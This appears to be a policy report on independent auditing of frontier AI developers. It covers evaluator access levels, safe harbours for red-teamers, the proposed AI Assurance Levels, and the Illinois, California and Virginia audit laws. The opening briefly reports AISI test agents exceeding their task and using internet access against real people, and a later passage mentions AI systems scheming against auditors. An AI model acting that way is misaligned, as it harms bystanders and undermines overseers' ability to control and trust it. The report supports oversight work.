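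AISI had a similar problem in its own testing. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

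In the Anthropic cases, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. An evaluator at AL1 can also turn safeguards off, so a secure test environment is needed even at the lowest level, where evaluators can't see the weights.

### Secure facilities, vetting and graded access

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, evaluators could examine the weights inside a secure enclave or another environment that blocks exports. The contract would require them to destroy the data afterwards. Before getting access, evaluators would go through security screening, and their organisation's defences would be assessed.

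Access would also vary by task and clearance. An evaluator testing chemistry knowledge would get only the connections needed for that work, and people with a higher clearance could see more. The framework also includes the logs and temporary accounts that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which require few resources and are worth having at every level of access.

The framework and the Access Levels differ most on fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues say that AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a form of write access to the model's internals, the riskiest kind in their framework. The disagreement probably matters less in practice than it seems to, because if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the company's servers and the company deletes it afterwards, nobody can tamper with the version that customers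 use. Someone could still misuse the copy while it exists, so there is reason to restrict and monitor the environment.

The two groups also use the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning traces in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the labels, put them in AL2. A company that promised "AL1 access" might therefore mean access with or without those traces. This inconsistency works against the common vocabulary that Hurel and colleagues want everyone to adopt.

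Some of the security measures could weaken the evaluation. Under the RUSI framework, the developer reviews the pattern of an evaluator's queries to spot attempts to copy the model, which would also show it the test questions. The parties could avoid this by having a third organisation hold the logs and open them only if it suspects theft. Vetting by the developer could also let it keep out critics, which is the same worry raised by OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff. A government clearance or a shared industry check would make that harder.

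Hurel and colleagues deliberately don't define "sufficient" access. A company that has decided to give access can use their framework to learn how to do so safely, but an evaluator can't use it to argue for more access.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers who test AI models have no contract, enclave or company contact. They use the public version with its safeguards on, which puts them below AL1. They can't determine what the underlying model can do, but they can find faults that affect the public.

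A safe harbour is meant to protect outside evaluators because their tests often look like attacks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) divides this protection into two promises by companies. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for disclosing faults. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for that research.

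A researcher needs both a promise that the company won't sue and an account that it won't close. The promise is of little use if the researcher loses the account on the first day of a study, and a researcher who could be sued may not dare to publish, even with a working account.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people, or offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account they suspend. Vouching is quicker for the company, but it favours researchers at well-known institutions. An appeal is open to everyone, though it would have to be fast to save a study in progress. Under either option, the company could still suspend anyone doing real damage.

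Several companies already run programmes that give selected researchers access. Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part. The EU Code's protection against retaliation seems to have the same limitation. Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour terms among their contractual controls, but these terms also help only people who have a contract.

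A safe harbour protects researchers but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that a company can reproduce the problem, and disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. Without such a system, a researcher who found a flaw in five chatbots might have to report it to five companies separately, and only some of them might have promised not to sue.

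But a company can waive only its own claims. It can't promise that a copyright holder won't sue a researcher who gets a model to reproduce a novel, or that a prosecutor won't treat the research as hacking. Only changes to the law could remove those risks.

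## A proposed standard for auditing AI companies: the AI Assurance Levels

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator can't tell from the model alone whether the company follows its own safety policy or whether a thief could copy the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the whole company, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) have a similar name but cover only an evaluator's access and time.

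Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, and its donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, though Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

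His 47 co-authors include staff of the product-testing firm UL Solutions, and of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out some of these audits. They know the work well, but they stand to gain from demand for it. Not every author endorses every claim.

### Why they audit the company as well as the model

The proposal defines auditing as using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. It covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best and who keep the weights private. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

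An auditor can be right about a model and still wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines a well-behaved flagship product while the company runs a riskier model internally.
- The company changes a filter or system prompt after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does harm as part of an agent that chains many steps.
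- The public interface is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

The Hugging Face break-in, six months later, was a case of the first kind.

Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and its governance. Hardware records can reveal a training run the company did not disclose. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

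*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues for a narrower scope, with each finding applying to a defined service or decision process rather than to a developer, model family or brand. For example, the same model might need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. An auditor could satisfy both proposals by examining the whole company and listing the versions and uses that the conclusion covers. Without that list, customers might assume that a favourable company audit had cleared every product.

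### The four levels

Each level adds to the access in the one before it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, reasoning traces, word probabilities, the company's written statements, some key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
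| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, detailed records of computing use, internal safety communications, any relevant employee | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections of buildings | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system for dangerous capabilities, tries some attacks and reads what the company provides. This can expose an obvious gap, such as a promised review that appears nowhere in the documents. The auditor mostly relies on the company's statements for everything else and could easily miss a model it wasn't told about. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

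An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, asks staff how they really make decisions, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This should catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results. It won't reliably catch fraud, because the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying.

At AAL-3, several auditors may examine anything and watch major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company pays the auditors. They should detect most concealment, including any large secret training run, unless someone has compromised the monitoring.

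AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Separate teams would make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and attack their own monitoring system to test it. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

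### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that only 40 named employees can access its model weights and that it would notice anyone copying them. An evaluator could learn almost nothing about either claim by questioning the model. The original weights may also still be in place after a theft, because the thief takes a copy.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the security policy and a signed statement from the company, and interviews the head of security. The auditor can report that the plan looks sensible and has no glaring gaps, but can't confirm that the number is 40.

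At AAL-2, the auditor hires penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and asks for a sample of access logs. The logs from one data centre show that 300 accounts, some belonging to former contractors, can open an older copy of the model. Once the company has closed those accounts, the auditor could say that the controls worked wherever the team looked, but another forgotten copy might exist elsewhere.

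At AAL-3, the auditor checks every known store of weights and monitors access over several years. The auditor could then conclude that nobody outside the list opened the weights by any monitored route. A dishonest administrator who could alter the logs might still escape detection.

At AAL-4, that administrator would have to get past tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections, and any colleague who reported a theft would be rewarded. The auditor could say that a theft would very probably have been discovered even if the company had tried to hide it.

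In this example, a business customer gains most from AAL-2, where the auditor reads logs instead of relying on the company's promises. A government worried about foreign spies would want a higher level.

### The baseline and the near-term goal

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because evaluators can already audit at that level. They recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean those that have, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods.

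AAL-1 is a low standard, and "review" seems a better word for it than "audit". Its proponents acknowledge that people in some other fields wouldn't call such work an audit. It also barely fits their own definition, since an auditor who accepts most statements without checking them hasn't verified much. They write that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", but they also count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

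METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came closer to AAL-2 because it drew on staff interviews and internal documents. But it covered only one risk, so it probably doesn't qualify as an AAL-2 audit of the company.

### Why the highest levels aren't feasible yet

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, an auditor needs confidence that nothing important is missing. One proposed method is compute accounting, or tracking how the company uses its chips. If the records account for 97% of the chips' time, any hidden training run must fit into the other 3%. For a company with enough chips, 3% could still be enough to train a dangerous model. Compute accounting also wouldn't detect an employee stealing the weights on a USB stick, since that takes no chip time.

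The information that would convince an auditor is often what the company most needs to protect. Companies could divide it among vetted auditors, and might eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. These proofs still take too much computing power at this scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure enclaves with the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models that customers don't use.

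Finally, switching off a filter can make an audit's conclusion false in seconds. To catch such changes, auditors would need either people permanently inside the company or equipment that reports changes automatically. One candidate is the data diode, which lets agreed information out of a data centre but nothing in.

Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. That now looks optimistic for AAL-3, because an AAL-3 auditor could examine whatever they liked, and even the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI can't do that. Brundage and colleagues also assumed that AI systems capable of sophisticated scheming against auditors were at least a few months away. That assumption looks weaker since the tests of GPT-6 Astra.

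### Lessons from other industries

Many industries accepted strict outside checks only after people died. The United States began requiring approval before a new drug could be sold after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues hope that AI companies will accept such checks before a disaster. They also say careful developers have reason to want their competitors audited too, citing China's 2008 milk scandal, which made consumers distrust other dairy companies for years.

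The proposal uses aviation as a warning about self-certification. Before the 737 MAX crashes, regulators had deferred too much to Boeing, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Penetration testing is a more encouraging example. Testers attack a company's systems and then help repair them, which suggests that an auditor can be both adversarial and cooperative.

Financial auditing, which gets the most attention, shows that outsiders can routinely read a company's secrets and publish a conclusion that investors rely on. But failures such as Enron and Wirecard show the danger of auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some accounting rules treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as too much from one client. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that limit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it may have to be higher.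 A higher limit would make it easier for new auditors to start up but would weaken the protection against dependence on one client.

They want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects accounting firms. It would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would help, but inspection doesn't guarantee good audits. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed for 2022, two decades after the Enron scandal led to its creation.

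### The AEF-1 conditions

An auditor can spend months inside a company and still lack independence. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard on minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, addresses this problem. The forum is a network of evaluators, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI at its launch.

AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure. The standard also covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. An evaluation by an unnamed organisation, like those that Google DeepMind and xAI have reported, would probably not meet the standard.

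AEF-1 and the Assurance Levels set different requirements, so a customer should ask about both. A three-week test could meet every AEF-1 condition but justify only AAL-1, while a six-month investigation could gather enough evidence for AAL-2 but break AEF-1 if the fee depended on a good result. About a dozen people helped write both documents, so their agreement is not independent support for either.

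The AI companies' own guidance is looser. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessors "where appropriate", which lets the companies decide when to use them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) is closer to AEF-1. It recommends an agreement that covers access, security, independence and legal protection, and suggests rotating evaluators so they don't become too familiar with the company. It also warns that giving a developer too much control over evaluators' notes could damage the assessment's credibility.

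### Cost, scarce auditors and badges

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the figures may be too low. At list prices, the AI analysis in METR's Hugging Face investigation would use up most of an AAL-1 budget, not counting salaries. Brundage and colleagues argue that automation should make audits cheaper and that companies should pay for higher levels only where mistakes would have serious consequences. Large developers can surely afford AAL-1, but it would be a greater burden on a small company whose model is nearly a year behind the frontier, and the proposed minimum applies to that company too.

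The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage told Fortune that accounting and testing firms or new companies could take on the work. The proposal also suggests training academics and letting specialists work under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. This arrangement would let scarce specialists contribute to more audits, although a lead auditor from an accounting firm may struggle to judge a specialist's work on model internals.

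Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies also own shares in them. As a compromise, lead auditors may hold no direct stake in the company they audit, while other team members must disclose theirs. Brundage and colleagues admit that demand for audits could exceed supply and encourage corner-cutting, so they want regular public figures on how much auditing the field can do. Lawmakers would be wise to check those figures before requiring audits.

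Companies may still treat a level as a badge. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, assumptions and exclusions. They also want a certificate to lapse or drop a level when something important changes. That is a good way to deal with outdated certificates, though nobody has yet agreed which changes are important enough.

The proposal doesn't fully address the risk that the name "AI Assurance Level" will mislead people. The level measures how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, and an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. That company could still truthfully advertise an "AAL-3 audit", and many customers would take it for a safety rating. Auditors could prevent this by letting companies quote the level only alongside the audit's conclusion.

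## Audit and auditor laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

The AI Assurance Levels are voluntary, but from 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state with such a requirement. In September, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors.

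### Disclosure came before audits

California was the first of the three states to try to require audits. SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, would have required developers to get an independent audit every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

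In 2025 California passed a lighter law, SB 53. One draft required a yearly outside audit of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, with results sent to the state's Attorney General. Legislators removed this requirement, along with audit clauses in bills on health-care algorithms and companion chatbots, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on a later bill.

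As passed, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as very similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed unsuccessfully for audits in both states.

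A developer can meet a disclosure duty like this by stating that it used no outside evaluators. That statement informs readers, but it doesn't give any evaluator access.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". A company is one if it meets two conditions:

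- It has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning.
- Together with its affiliates, it had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Anthropic and OpenAI both qualify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the flagship model in the EU example, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, would fall outside the Illinois law. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could train a far bigger model without needing an audit, though it would still have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

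The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm counts only if the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An auditor hired under this law therefore has no reason to check whether a chatbot is biased or bad for children.

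Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028. A company that first passes the revenue threshold in 2028 would have until about 1 April 2029 to hire an auditor, because newcomers get 90 days. The first audit reports could be slow to appear, because the frameworks are due on the day the audit duty begins and the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

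The engrossed Illinois bill, the version that left the first chamber, has the same wording on AI as the final act, so the audit duty did not change late in the process.

### The auditor's qualifications and pay

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state agency has to approve the choice. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, much as Brundage and colleagues suggested.

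The generally accepted standards are less clear because frontier AI auditing is new. The first auditors will probably adapt accountants' general standards for assurance work, which cover how to gather evidence but not how to judge a test for biological weapons risk.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. This rules out an auditor who owns the developer's shares or gets a bonus for a clean report. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a firm that also earns $20 million a year advising the developer has one.

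The act also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, require auditors to rotate, or bar them from taking a job with the developer afterwards. A developer that dislikes its report can hire another auditor the next year. These omissions are serious because the market has so few clients.

### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. This is an advance on voluntary testing, where an evaluator cannot compel a developer to hand over a document.

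The developer can still set security rules that forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Some of these rules are reasonable for sensitive files, but an auditor who couldn't take notes on an access log would struggle to defend a finding based on it. "Materials" also most naturally means documents and records, and the act doesn't mention testing a model, examining its weights or interviewing staff. An auditor who wanted to do these things would have to argue that the job required it.

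The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list the audit team, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

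Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. METR negotiated a right to describe the effect of Anthropic's redactions, but the Illinois act gives auditors no such right.

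Even state officials seem to be entitled only to the redacted copy. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for them might be redacted. The act also doesn't require auditors to warn the state if they find something alarming.

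### What an auditor would check

The audit covers compliance with only one section of the act, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) describes it as covering the act's obligations generally. That section covers the safety framework, the reports on new models, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor may well look at incidents anyway, because the framework has to describe how the developer handles them.

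Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, to have a safety committee review the results before release, and to use an outside evaluator for its biggest launches. The developer releases six models in 2028. The auditor first checks that the framework covers the ten topics listed in the act, such as risk thresholds, the security of model weights, and risks from models used only internally. The auditor then compares the promises with the records: the test dates, the committee's minutes, the outside evaluator's contract, and the summaries sent to the state.

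Five releases comply. For the sixth, the committee met three days after the launch. If the auditor considers the late meeting material, the report must describe it and give the company's explanation. It might also recommend a system that blocks a launch until the committee has signed off.

The act doesn't define "substantially complied", so each auditor has to judge whether the company has met that standard. One auditor might accept a single late meeting in a year, while another might find that reviewing the most dangerous model after its release defeats the purpose of having a committee.

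A competitor might promise much less. Its framework could treat a model as dangerous only if the model can design a complete working weapon without human help. The company could check this with a short multiple-choice test and use outside evaluators when it sees fit. If the framework covers all ten topics and the company does everything it promised, it gets a clean report, while the more careful company has a deviation on its record.

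This can happen because, under the act, each developer describes how it "approaches" the ten topics and defines its own thresholds. A developer that expects an audit therefore has some reason to promise less. A few other provisions discourage this. Frameworks are public, so critics can compare them, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Describing a flimsy test as rigorous might also break the ban on misleading statements. But none of these provisions lets the auditor fail a company because its thresholds are too high.

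Two proposals from June 2026, both described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would deal with this better because reviewers under either one could object to the multiple-choice test. Anthropic suggested that outside evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report, covering the quality of its reasoning, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluators agree with the developer about the level of risk. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have auditors assess whether a developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it.

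The Illinois audit is still worth having because companies do break their own safety promises, and an outsider who reads only published reports would rarely discover a breach such as a committee meeting three days late.

### Small fines

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's main duties in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement and breaking the developer's own framework. A developer whose framework sets a deadline for a committee meeting could therefore be fined for holding it late, while a competitor that set no deadline would not be.

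A fine of $1 million is small for the companies involved, at 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost, so a developer that skipped its first audit might lose no more money than if it had complied, though its reputation would suffer. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of turnover.

An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty of its own and doesn't take the model off the market. To impose a penalty, the state would have to bring a case about the underlying violation. Members of the public can't sue under the act.

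### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

The first version of SB 813, in 2025, offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for accepting outside checks. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes it, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the developer could defeat a resulting claim by proving that it held a certificate (an affirmative defence), unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

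If a certified medical chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose because its developer was negligent, the patient could have proved the negligence and still lost the case. The committee warned in its analysis that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause.

The certifiers would have had little supervision. Each would have audited its own independence, and the Attorney General could not have changed their plans. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify and that it was one of them. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which are usually on opposite sides of liability cases, both opposed the bill.

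By May 2025 legislators had weakened the defence in the California Legislature's *SB 813 (McNerney)* to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The bill stalled anyway, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would offer a different type of legal protection.

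The 2026 version became a plan for a state commission. By July the commission was to have seven members and write two sets of standards, one for complying with California law and a more demanding one for safety. "Independent verification organisations", or IVOs, would check companies against the safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. On 24 August legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group.

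Very little of the legal protection remains. In a lawsuit about harm from AI, the fact that someone carried out an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer of the medical chatbot could show the court that it had paid for an audit, and the patient could reply that the auditor never tested doses. This seems about right, because it gives companies a modest reason to get a good audit without letting a certificate count for more than the evidence behind it.

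### What SB 813 does now

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), assigns the work to California's Government Operations Agency, which must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending one by 1 January 2028. GovBuddy's summary is less reliable than the statutory text because it still describes the abandoned commission.

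An applicant must explain its qualifications and its proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result. Once designated, it must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that bear on its independence. It can lose its designation for reasons that include lying in an audit report, poor cybersecurity and a conflict of interest.

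No company has to hire an IVO. SB 813 expressly says that developers can release and run AI systems in California without any audit, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the wrong impression. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

### The registry under AB 1405

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public registry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, covered only audits required by state statute, but the final wording also covers voluntary ones.

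An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 would need to register. An evaluator like METR probably wouldn't need to register to test how long a task a model can complete, because that test doesn't check legal compliance. Some work will fall in between, such as reviewing whether a company's safety tests were good enough to support a statement the law requires, and evaluators will need guidance from the agency on those cases.

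To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedure. Unlike a usual licence, registration involves no test of the auditor's competence. The law requires every audit team to have the necessary skills, but the state would normally learn that a team lacked them only after somebody complained.

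The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not:

- have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- audit a system or process that it helped to design or run
- assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months

California's registry is thus nearly the reverse of Singapore's accreditation, which examines competence but has no published test of independence.

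An earlier version of the law had a useful rule that barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could accept an offer within days of finishing.

Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the law's rules on independence and reporting, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids making accountants follow two overlapping codes. But the accounting profession mostly audits finances, and the state will depend on its standards to stop a firm from taking on AI work it doesn't understand.

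The auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must list the faults the auditor found, suggest fixes where appropriate, and disclose any gaps in the evidence or access. Illinois should copy this disclosure requirement. The company doesn't have to publish the report, and the auditor doesn't have to send it to the state. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, but the act sets no fines of its own.

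| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main date | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria for IVOs by January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 |
| Must a company hire an auditor? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company |
| Who gets the report? | The developer, with redacted copies for the state and the public | Not specified | The audited company |
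| Main penalty | Fines for the developer | The IVO can lose its designation | The auditor can lose its registration |

### Virginia's study

Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes to plan. The coalition is not neutral, since it advised on the Illinois and California bills. Such studies also often don't lead to laws. Virginia could learn from California whether a state can define a good AI auditor before many exist.

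### Should auditors or audits come first?

Several California bills to require AI audits had failed, and the Assembly committee thought this was because the state had no rules for auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups complained that the market for AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no framework for auditors' professional conduct. The committee concluded that the state first needed rules on who could conduct an audit and how.

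In 2024, the Business Software Alliance told Singapore that AI testing was too immature to be required. It later argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside audits, and what those audits should cover, before creating a class of state-approved auditors. Each argument is reasonable alone, but together they would postpone both steps, because California couldn't require audits without qualified auditors or define qualified auditors without a requirement.

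The alliance's criticisms of the details are stronger. SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have a minimum amount of experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods, so the value of the designation will depend on how strict the agency is. The alliance also asked who decides which standards count as "identified" in a lawsuit. The final law doesn't make this clear, apparently because the clause stayed in after the commission that would have set the standards was dropped.

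The alliance instead prefers impact assessments, in which companies examine the risks of their own systems. These are useful, but they bring back the conflict of interest that outside audits are meant to avoid. Not all members agreed with the alliance's opposition. OpenAI, a member, supported both California bills, and the Assembly analysis reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill.

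Supporters made a better case for the original California plan than for what passed. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, backed both bills in June as "a thoughtful and durable framework". The Alliance for Secure AI especially liked the proposed standing commission, which could update safety standards as the technology changed. The commission was removed, so the agency can still revise its criteria for auditors, but nobody is responsible for writing a safety standard for them to apply.

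In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the Illinois bill's Senate sponsor says the state should put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". A fixed date also gives auditing firms a reason to hire and train people, which a voluntary scheme may not. But too few auditors may be ready by 2028, and developers may settle for whoever is available.

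*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers published in November, advises California on carrying out SB 53. Under the approach in the title, companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers works at Transluce, which would probably benefit from the first recommendation.

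The report also lists how detailed safety frameworks should be among the important early decisions, and this decision is important in Illinois too. If regulators expected a framework to name its tests, its thresholds and who can stop a launch, auditors would have something definite to check, and companies would find it harder to pass with vague promises.

### The risk from Washington

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal statute. The Trump administration's opposition doesn't cancel a state law by itself, and Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its act even though the administration strongly opposed any state laws regulating AI developers. Developers have reason to want one national rule. TechNet, a trade group, complained to California legislators about a growing patchwork of state measures, citing an Ohio bill on IVOs and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

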